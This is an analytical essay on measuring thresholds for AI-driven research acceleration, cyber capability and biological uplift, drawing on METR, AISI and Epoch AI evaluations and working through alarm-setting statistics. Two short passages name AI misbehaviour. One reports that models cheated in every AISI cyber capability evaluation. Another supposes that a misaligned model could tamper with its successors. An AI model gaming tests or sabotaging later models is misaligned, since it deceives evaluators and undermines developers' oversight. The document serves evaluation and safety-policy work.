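METR had already questioned this kind of reasoning in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

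METR mainly criticized a survey of staff who used the model. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it completely.

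Small samples remained a problem in April. In the Mythos Preview survey, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. If those 18 people were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, the true share could be from 6% to 48%.

The February argument also relied on internal research tests and monitoring that Anthropic did not publish. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said it had seen some of this material through other collaborations but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

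### Better measures of researchers' gains

A randomised trial would avoid the problems of surveys. An evaluator collects tasks from software developers, allows AI on a random half of the tasks, and compares completion times. METR ran such a trial but reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the trial now underestimates how much time AI saves. The bias will grow as developers come to depend on AI.

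Researchers can at least improve surveys by asking about speed and value separately, as METR (2026) did in May. Respondents reported working about three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One possible reason is that people take on extra tasks that AI makes quick but that would not have been worth doing before.

Measures of output can mislead, even though they seem more objective than opinion. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

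In July METR (2026) published an attempt by Thomas Kwa, one of the inventors of the time horizon, to work out the productivity gain from that figure. Kwa's model has two equations:

*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1)

*M* is the observed increase in code, here 8, and *U* is the unknown gain in researcher output. The speed-up in coding per hour is *g*, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. σ describes how easily extra code can substitute for other research work. When σ is low, more code is of little use without more of that other work. The model assumes that researchers divide their time optimally between coding and other research work.

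Solving the equations for *M* = 8 gives these gains in researcher output:

| Time spent on coding before AI | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One half | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The result barely depends on σ, the hardest quantity to estimate, because the effects of σ happen to nearly cancel when *M* is close to e², or about 7.4. The share of time spent on coding matters much more. Kwa concludes that researchers at Anthropic are plausibly more than twice as productive.

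Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, and coding took up half the time, useful code could at most double. An eightfold increase would then mean most of the extra code was worth little. One commenter describes something similar in product development, where AI lets a team test more ideas but good ones turn up about as often as before.

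Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a lower estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*. He estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later.

### The expenditure horizon

These estimates all depend on how people work with AI, but METR has also proposed measuring what AI agents can do alone. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement on an optimisation problem as a human would for the same money. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget covers the agent's running costs, human wages and the computing power for experiments.

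METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two prolific contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human labour, worth roughly $2,500. METR then had six agents try to improve on a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. The runs cost more than $10,000 in total. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the horizons ranged only from $0 to $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys a speed-up of about 1.2%. By comparison, efficiency in the contest has by some measures improved 700-fold since GPT-2.

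This is evidence against large autonomous contributions to that problem, at least by the models METR tested. It is weaker evidence about acceleration inside a company, where people and AI work together and may achieve more than either would alone. METR also admits that its setup was inefficient, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If agents come to outperform people at every budget, the two cost curves will no longer cross and the measure will stop working. By many definitions, AI research would then be automated.

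### METR inside Anthropic

By August, Anthropic's own estimate was close to the threshold. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of the time were low, but thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

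METR reviewed that risk report as part of a larger investigation. Its evaluators worked inside the company from mid-August to the end of October, doing the work of two to three full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment except free use of Claude, which it needed mostly for data analysis.

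METR fitted a trend to Anthropic's AECI scores, dating each model from the day most employees could use it so that models Anthropic never released could be included. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted about equally well.

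With models from all developers included, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Most of the team concluded from this and from the confidential evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

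In informal Slack polls, staff had estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treats this as very loose evidence. The next table lists it with the other estimates and converts each into overall progress using the same assumptions as before.

| Estimate | Gain in labour | Overall speed-up if algorithms supply half of growth | Overall speed-up if they supply four fifths |
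|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, before Mythos Preview | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| METR's survey, top of the value range | 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Kwa's model, half of time on coding | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Mythos Preview survey | 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Slack polls, October | 12 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Only the Slack polls, the least careful source, imply a doubling. The estimates come from different months, and better models may have increased the gains between spring and autumn. Still, the gap suggests that causes other than AI contributed to the measured acceleration, that the chain of assumptions is too pessimistic, or that researchers gain more from AI than the careful estimates indicate.

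The measured trend surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR published. On November 10 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. Everyone who wrote its update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast is subject to the same uncertainty about how much progress to attribute to AI.

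### What an 80% share implies

Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That is a fair reading if the comparison is with the earlier rate. But Anthropic's policy also requires double the rate that it would expect without AI, and METR's numbers imply that this rate has risen too. If progress runs at *r* times the old rate and AI accounts for a share *s* of the increase, then:

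speed-up from AI = *r* / (1 + (1 − *s*)(*r* − 1))

With *r* at 1.9 and *s* at 80%, progress without AI would be 1.18 times as fast as the old rate, so AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast. With *s* still at 80%, *r* would have to reach 2.7 for AI to have doubled the rate. The measured acceleration is therefore well short of the threshold on this condition, unless AI's share is higher than METR thinks, but close to it on the other condition.

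The share itself is hard to define when causes work together. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

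Once Tadepalli counts the extra research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

A hypothetical case shows why such shares are hard to interpret. If AI doubles labour and the company also doubles its research compute, software progress becomes twice as fast. Without the AI it would be 1.37 times as fast as before, so AI seems responsible for 63% of the gain. Without the extra compute it would be 1.46 times as fast, so compute seems responsible for 54%. The shares add up to 117% because each input makes the other more useful. And if the company bought the extra compute only because AI made it worthwhile, removing AI would remove the whole gain. Tadepalli's figure and METR's may therefore differ partly because they are answers to different questions.

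### Should the cause matter?

A developer could avoid this estimate by acting whenever the rate of progress doubles, whatever the reason. The test Anterola and colleagues propose works roughly this way, since it uses only scores and dates. Outsiders could check much more of the result, and a company could not use unpublished interviews to explain away an acceleration. Rapid progress is also a problem whether it comes from Claude or from more hiring, because it shortens the lead time of every warning.

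The main objection is false alarms. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep, apparently because of a new way of training models. A twofold threshold could have been triggered then, although there was little sign of AI improving itself. Anthropic wants to detect a feedback loop, which human ingenuity or a larger budget does not create. The safeguards also differ, because if AI does much of the research, a misaligned model could tamper with its successors, while buying chips does not create this risk.

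A threshold that ignores the cause of progress can also fail to trigger when AI takes over research, if a slowdown elsewhere keeps the trend straight. Anthropic accepted the same gap in its July revision, but the change could still trigger its separate threshold for AI replacing researchers.

The case for ignoring the cause of a doubling is stronger for deciding when to investigate than for deciding what to do afterwards. A doubling from any source could oblige a company to open its records to outside reviewers, whose findings about the cause would help determine the safeguards. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to such a review, but Anthropic could withhold the evidence from the public and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

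## Thresholds for cyber attacks and biological weapons

Misuse thresholds also need a comparison with what people could do without AI, since attackers could cause some of the damage anyway. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold concerns the additional harm that a model makes possible, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic still tests cyber skills but has had no cyber threshold since version 3.0 of its policy.

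### Seven months ahead of trend, or less than one

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview largely because of its cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a variant of the method behind Epoch's general index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April 2026, was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

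*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis published a month earlier, puts Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of the trend, or 2.6 months at the 90th percentile. It fits a straight line to the log-odds of the best earlier scores on each benchmark, calculates how many months ahead of that line the new model is, and takes the median across benchmarks. By this method, GPT-5.5 was slightly further ahead than Mythos Preview, at 1.36 months.

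The two analyses partly describe different models. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one, which it gave to its partners in April. According to Epoch AI, the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills, and some of the first published test results came from that version.

They also disagree about CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, and *How good is Mythos?* treats this small gap as its strongest evidence against a jump. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks are described too vaguely to solve, so it counts 95% as a perfect score. It suspects that the true ceiling is even lower and that the benchmark is essentially saturated. The next table shows how the gap between the two models, measured in log-odds, grows as the assumed ceiling falls, using 85% as a hypothetical lower ceiling.

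| Score of a perfect model | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.59 | 1.50 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 1.94 | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| 85% | 3.78 | 3.24 | 0.54 |

A model's estimated lead also depends on how its benchmark results are combined. A model that is 0, 0, 1, 8 and 12 months ahead on five benchmarks has a median lead of 1 month and an average lead of 4.2 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead on Epoch AI's index comes from a few benchmarks with big jumps, including two that came out too late for the earlier analysis. These newer tests had room to show a difference between strong models, so Epoch AI's estimate is probably the better guide to the version that Anthropic's partners received.

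One remaining weakness of the index is that its benchmarks allow different numbers of attempts. Most give a model one attempt per task, but a few count a success in any of 8, 12 or 16. A model that succeeds 20% of the time on one attempt would succeed at least once in eight independent attempts 83% of the time, and in sixteen 97% of the time, so the benchmarks that allow more attempts saturate much sooner.

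The benchmarks also mostly test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, and provide little evidence of whether it can find new ones. To measure discovery, Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May, so it would have crossed a threshold of twice the baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In the heavily audited code library curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

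### Three scores from the same runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built simulated company networks called cyber ranges. A complete attack on one of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each attempted the attack ten times.

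Evaluators can score those attempts by the average number of steps completed, the best run, or the share of runs that completed all 32 steps. The table shows when a 50% threshold would trigger on each score. The figure for Opus 4.6's best run comes from *How good is Mythos?*.

| Score | Opus 4.6 (February) | Mythos Preview (April) | First model to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run | 28 steps (88%) | 32 steps (100%) | Opus 4.6 or an earlier model |
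| Average steps | 16 steps (50%) | 22 steps (69%) | Opus 4.6, with nothing to spare |
| Runs completed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | A newer version of Mythos Preview (6 of 10) |

If the threshold is the same percentage for all three scores, the best run always reaches it first or at the same time as the others. The best run's score is at least as high as the average share of steps completed. That average is at least as high as the share of runs completed, because each completed run counts as 100% and the others count as at least 0%. At a threshold of 80%, the best run would have triggered with Opus 4.6, while the other two scores would not have triggered even with the first version of Mythos Preview.

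A threshold based on the best run has to specify the number of runs, since extra attempts raise the chance of a high score. AISI gave some older models only five runs at the full budget, which puts them at a disadvantage when models are compared by their best run.

The share of completed runs is very noisy. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the 95% interval is about 7% to 65%. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally good and completed three runs between them, there would be about a 10% chance that Mythos Preview completed all three. Evaluators also have no past trend to extend for this score, since every older model scored zero.

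The average number of steps completed shows progress earlier, but it counts easy and hard steps equally. Anterola and colleagues model an attack's chance of success as the product of the chances of success at each stage. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete about 22% of its runs, and one that averaged 22 steps would complete about 46%. The actual shares were 0% and 30%. This suggests that a few hard steps stop most attempts, though ten runs are too few to prove it.

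The right score depends partly on how much a failed attempt hurts the attacker. AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An attacker can keep trying against a network like that, so the best run is informative. If one failure would alert the defenders, the share of completed runs is more relevant. A developer could reasonably use the best run for an alert threshold and the share of completed runs for the capability threshold.

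The choice of score can also change which model ranks first. Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On AISI's expert-level tasks, which test single skills, GPT-5.5 led 71.4% to 68.6%, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. Both gaps are small, which was a surprise because Anthropic had expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills.

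The rankings also depend on the budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. *How good is Mythos?* points out that GPT-5.5 costs a fifth to a quarter as much per token, so a comparison at equal cost would favour GPT-5.5.

### Time horizons for cyber tasks

AISI also uses its single-skill tasks to estimate time horizons at an 80% success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for these horizons fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

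Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made separate estimates with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the firm's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about 3 hours at a 50% success rate. The next table uses all four doubling times to show how long horizons would take to grow from that level to a threshold of one working week.

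| Estimate | Doubling time | Months from 3 hours to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 37 |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 30 |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 21 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 18 |

Progress is 1.7 times as fast in AISI's later estimate as in its earlier one, so a threshold that triggers when progress becomes twice as fast would not have triggered before Mythos Preview. Lyptus's two figures also differ by a factor of 1.7, but this understates the change because the long-run trend includes the recent fast period. AISI's estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

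AISI calculates these horizons by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the strongest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with it, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than 8 hours on every attempt. The limit makes models comparable over time, but an attacker can use more tokens. A developer therefore needs tests with a fixed token limit to measure the trend, and tests with a higher limit to decide whether a model has reached a level threshold.

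In AISI's tests of AI agents, raising the budget also changed how fast frontier capabilities appeared to improve. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

A company that restricts access to a dangerous model gains time only until open-weight models catch up. In AISI's July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released 4 months earlier on single-skill tasks and nearly 7 months earlier on The Last Ones, a multi-step cyber range. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the range, then stalled. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has few of them, so it is safer for defenders to plan for the 4-month gap.

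### A range that gave no warning

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest models in the test solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

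The share of completed runs went from 0% to 100% between one model and the next. Thresholds at 20% and 90% would have triggered on the same model, so an alert threshold on this score would have given no lead time. Partial credit for progress through the network might have given some warning if GPT-5.6 Sol had got further than its predecessors.

Time and cost still distinguish the two models that solved the range. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these figures:

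| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer model was 2.8 times as fast and cost 61% less. Speed and cost remain useful scales after success rates reach 100%, and they matter for misuse because more people can afford a cheaper attack and repeat it more easily.

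AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold for cyber capability. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model for which OpenAI had been unable to rule out such capabilities, got a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the newer benchmarks in Epoch AI's index.

Private testers have also run out of difficult public tests. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that Armadin's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He thinks evaluators are still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

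### Measuring harm instead of skill

Anterola and colleagues propose converting cyber capability into expected harm per year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

This would put thresholds like Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's on one scale. It would also identify cases that separate measures miss. Suppose a model leads to 50% more attempts and raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%. Neither the number of attempts nor the chance of success has doubled, but expected harm is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as high.

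The baseline for harm from cybercrime is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which they regard as a lower bound because many victims never report their losses. If a threshold were set at $10 billion of additional harm, a model would reach it by increasing harm by 2% on the first baseline or by 60% on the second.

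The calculation also depends on how the company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. Restricting access lowers the factor, and letting anyone download the model can raise it above 1. A model could therefore be below a threshold while only selected partners have it, then cross the threshold after a public release. Anterola and colleagues chose the success rates, attack volumes and exposure factors as illustrations, so for now the method is better for showing what evidence is missing than for setting a limit.

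### How uplift trials work

For biological weapons, evaluators can directly measure how much a model helps people by running an uplift trial. They randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. The control group can use ordinary sources such as the internet, and the other group can also use the model. Experts grade the results, and the uplift ratio is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it.

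Anthropic used a written trial of this kind to help judge whether its models would substantially help a moderately well-funded state weapons programme. The threshold in the trial was a ratio of 2. One model reached 1.82, and a later one, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 1.97. But in a later trial, a newer model gave less help than its predecessor.

It is hard to say how much help a ratio of 1.97 represents without the control group's score. Compare two invented trials:

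| Without the model | With the model | Gain in points | Uplift ratio | Odds ratio | Twofold mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 22 | 2.1 | 2.9 | Triggered |
| 40% | 75% | 35 | 1.9 | 4.5 | Not triggered |

The second model helped more in percentage points and multiplied the odds of success by more, but only the first crosses the threshold.

The ratio also has a ceiling, because nobody can score above 100%. If the control group scores 50%, the ratio can't exceed 2, and if it scores 60%, the ratio can't exceed 1.67. A twofold threshold is therefore impossible to reach when the control group scores above 50%. Control groups may well improve as search engines and public information get better. If a company kept the same task and the same required ratio, the threshold would then become harder and harder to trigger.

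When success rates are low, a ratio exaggerates small differences. If 1% of the control group succeeds and 2% of the group with the model does, the ratio is 2, although the model helped only one person in a hundred. That may still matter if a single success could kill many people. But for expected harm per attempt, the relevant number is the gain in percentage points, which is 1 here and 35 in the second row of the table.

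Even percentage points can mislead if they come from grades. A written plan that earns 60% of the marks does not have a 60% chance of working, because one serious mistake can ruin it. Evaluators could report the share of plans without such a mistake alongside the average grade, though that share might be zero in both groups.

### What a few volunteers can change

The groups in Anthropic's trials were small, which matters a lot when a ratio of 1.97 is so close to the mark of 2. If the control group averaged 30%, for example, a ratio of 1.82 would mean an average of 54.6% with the model. A ratio of 1.97 would mean 59.1%, less than one point below the 60% needed to reach 2.

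If each group also had ten people, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.97 would run from about 1.4 to 2.8. Distinguishing an average of 54.6% from one of 59.1% would take about 85 people in each group, so a reversal between two models could easily be due to chance.

The control group affects the ratio particularly strongly because its average is the denominator. If one of its ten members had scored 50% instead of 20%, that average would have risen from 30% to 33% and the ratio would have fallen from 1.97 to 1.79. The chance assignment of one volunteer could therefore change the ratio by more than the difference between Anthropic's two models.

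Larger trials would reduce this noise, but a written task would still not test the practical difficulty of laboratory work. The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was inconclusive. When Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their expected-harm method to biology, they found the evidence too limited to support any numerical threshold. Until better evidence exists, a company that uses an uplift ratio could at least publish both groups' scores and sizes, and set a second threshold in percentage points in case the control group scores too high for the ratio to be useful.

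## Deciding when to raise the alarm under uncertainty

An uplift ratio of 1.97 from a small trial leaves it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold of 2. The company still needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. It can do so when its best estimate reaches the threshold, when the highest plausible value does (the pessimistic end of the interval for a dangerous skill), or only when even the lowest plausible value does, so that the crossing is nearly certain.

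Suppose a company sets a threshold at a 40-hour time horizon, and that horizons double every four months. METR estimated the horizon of Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

| Rule | Horizon it uses | When the model family crosses 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic end | 55 hours | 1.8 months ago |
| Best estimate | 16 hours | in 5.3 months |
| Near certainty | 8.5 hours | in 8.9 months |

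If later measurements are equally uncertain, the choice of rule moves the alarm by almost 11 months. If the true horizon is 16 hours, the alarm comes about 7 months before the real crossing under the pessimistic rule and more than 3 months after it under the near-certainty rule.

When capabilities are rising, a mistaken alarm about a level threshold is usually just early, because later models will reach that level. A mistaken alarm about a rate threshold may stay wrong, since progress may never speed up that much.

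### What each mistake costs

Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed crossing. Raising the alarm costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and staying quiet costs *pM*. The company should therefore raise the alarm when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Acting on the best estimate means raising the alarm when the probability that the threshold has been crossed is about 50%, which makes sense if a missed crossing and a false alarm are equally bad. Acting on the pessimistic end of a 95% interval means raising it at 2.5%, which makes sense if a missed crossing is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. Waiting for near certainty, such as 97.5%, makes sense if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a missed crossing.

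METR's interval for Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty above the best estimate is roughly bell-shaped on a log scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above the threshold of 2. A rule based only on the best estimate would not trigger an alarm, because 1.9 is below 2. But with a 40% chance of a crossing, a company should act if it thinks missing one is at least one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Most people who worry about runaway AI research would put the ratio much higher.

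In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They note that counting everything a company does would be simple and hard to evade, but would leave no computing power exempt for safety research. An alarm that is always on would likewise never miss a threshold crossing, but it would give no information.

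The right probability for raising the alarm also depends on what the company will do in response. If missing a crossing is 99 times as bad as running an unnecessary round of tests, the company should run the tests once the probability of a crossing reaches 1%. If missing a crossing is only three times as bad as halting development unnecessarily, the company should halt at 25%. A plausible crossing of an early warning threshold is therefore a much stronger reason to prepare than to halt development. METR drew a similar distinction in its review of Anthropic's August risk report, judging a crossing plausible but the risk of catastrophe low.

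### How far below the threshold to put the alert

An alert threshold has to allow for growth between tests. If horizons double every *D* months and the company needs *m* months of warning, then:

alert threshold = capability threshold × 2^(−*m*/*D*)

If tests are six months apart and horizons double every four months, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(6/4) = 2.8 between tests. The alert must therefore be set at about 35% of the threshold, or 14 hours for a 40-hour threshold. This only guarantees an alert before horizons cross the threshold. If the company also needs three months to put safeguards in place, it has to allow for nine months of growth.

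| Warning needed | Alert level if horizons double every 4 months | Alert level if they double every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24 hours (59%) | 20 hours (50%) |
| 6 months | 14 hours (35%) | 10 hours (25%) |
| 9 months | 8.4 hours (21%) | 5 hours (12.5%) |

Mythos Preview's best estimate, 16 hours, would have set off the six-month alert. The model would have set off the nine-month alert under all three rules, because even the lower end of its interval was 8.5 hours. The choice of rule matters less when the alert threshold is low enough.

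Allowing for measurement error as well as warning time makes the alert much earlier, though. The top of the interval for Mythos Preview is 3.4 times the best estimate. A company that wanted nine months of warning even if its measurements were too low by that factor would need an alert at 2.4 hours, barely above GPT-5's horizon. On the expected trend, that alert would come 16 months before the crossing.

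The margin also fails if progress speeds up. Suppose the company sets its alert at 14 hours because it expects a four-month doubling time, but the real doubling time is three months. A model family just under the alert at one test would cross 40 hours four and a half months later, six weeks before the next test. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Companies would therefore be wise to calculate their margins with a shorter doubling time than the recent one.

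Rate thresholds are harder to warn about because one new model can change the estimated speed-up a lot. Cotra reports that in early November 2026, Anthropic stated in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research. It declared the threshold met about a week later, so investors and the public had very little warning.

### How soon a real speed-up would show

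Even a company that constantly monitors the trend will notice a change of slope late. Ho and colleagues used simulations to measure this delay. They generated models, typically 600 over ten years, whose capabilities rose steadily until a chosen date and faster after it. Each model got scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, excluding scores too close to 0% or 100%. They then estimated capabilities from the remaining scores and fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier models, estimating the breakpoint as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor.

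With moderate noise, the method detected a doubled rate within two to three months when every model sped up. It did not detect larger accelerations much sooner. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it eightfold, from half the standard level to four times that level, made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The paper's main text and appendix give different settings for some of these simulations, so the figures are a rough guide.

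The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose the prior chance that progress has doubled is 10%, and the method catches every real doubling. In 1,000 such cases, it would raise 100 correct alarms and 342 false ones, so only 23% of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag cases to investigate, not as proof. A stricter test would raise fewer false alarms but take longer to respond.

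Epoch AI used a more cautious method on real data in April 2026. It compared eight curves by how well each predicted later models from earlier ones. One of the curves could include a bend, but only if the bend improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping a single model would change which curve ranked first, and filled in daily values so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. These precautions make it harder to mistake noise for acceleration. But the main test used predictions up to six months ahead, so the method is better suited to judging whether progress has already accelerated than to giving early warning.

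### A handful of models

A single company has far fewer frontier models than the simulations include. Suppose its scores normally rise by 14 index points a year, it releases a frontier model every two months, and each score has a standard error of 2 points, which is about what Anthropic's recent intervals imply. The company wants to detect whether this rate has doubled to 28, so it raises the alarm if the fitted slope is above 21 points a year.

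The standard error of a fitted slope is σ / √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)², where σ is the error of one score, *t* is each model's release date in years and *t̄* is the average date. The standard error shrinks when the fit includes more models or covers a longer period.

| Models in the recent trend | Months covered | Standard error of the slope | Chance of a false alarm (and of missing a doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
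| 3 | 4 | 8.5 points a year | 20% |
| 4 | 6 | 5.4 points a year | 10% |
| 5 | 8 | 3.8 points a year | 3% |
| 7 | 12 | 2.3 points a year | 0.1% |

The company needs about eight months to get both error rates below 5%. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the company knows the exact baseline and when the change began, and that its errors on each model are independent.

If the company waited for a measured slope of 28 before raising the alarm, it would miss a true doubling half the time, however many models it had, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. To catch a doubling reliably, it has to raise the alarm at a measured ratio below 2.

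More measurements would help, and unreleased models could provide some. But the estimate for Anthropic is still fragile if adding a few of these models can move it from about 1.7 to 1.9.

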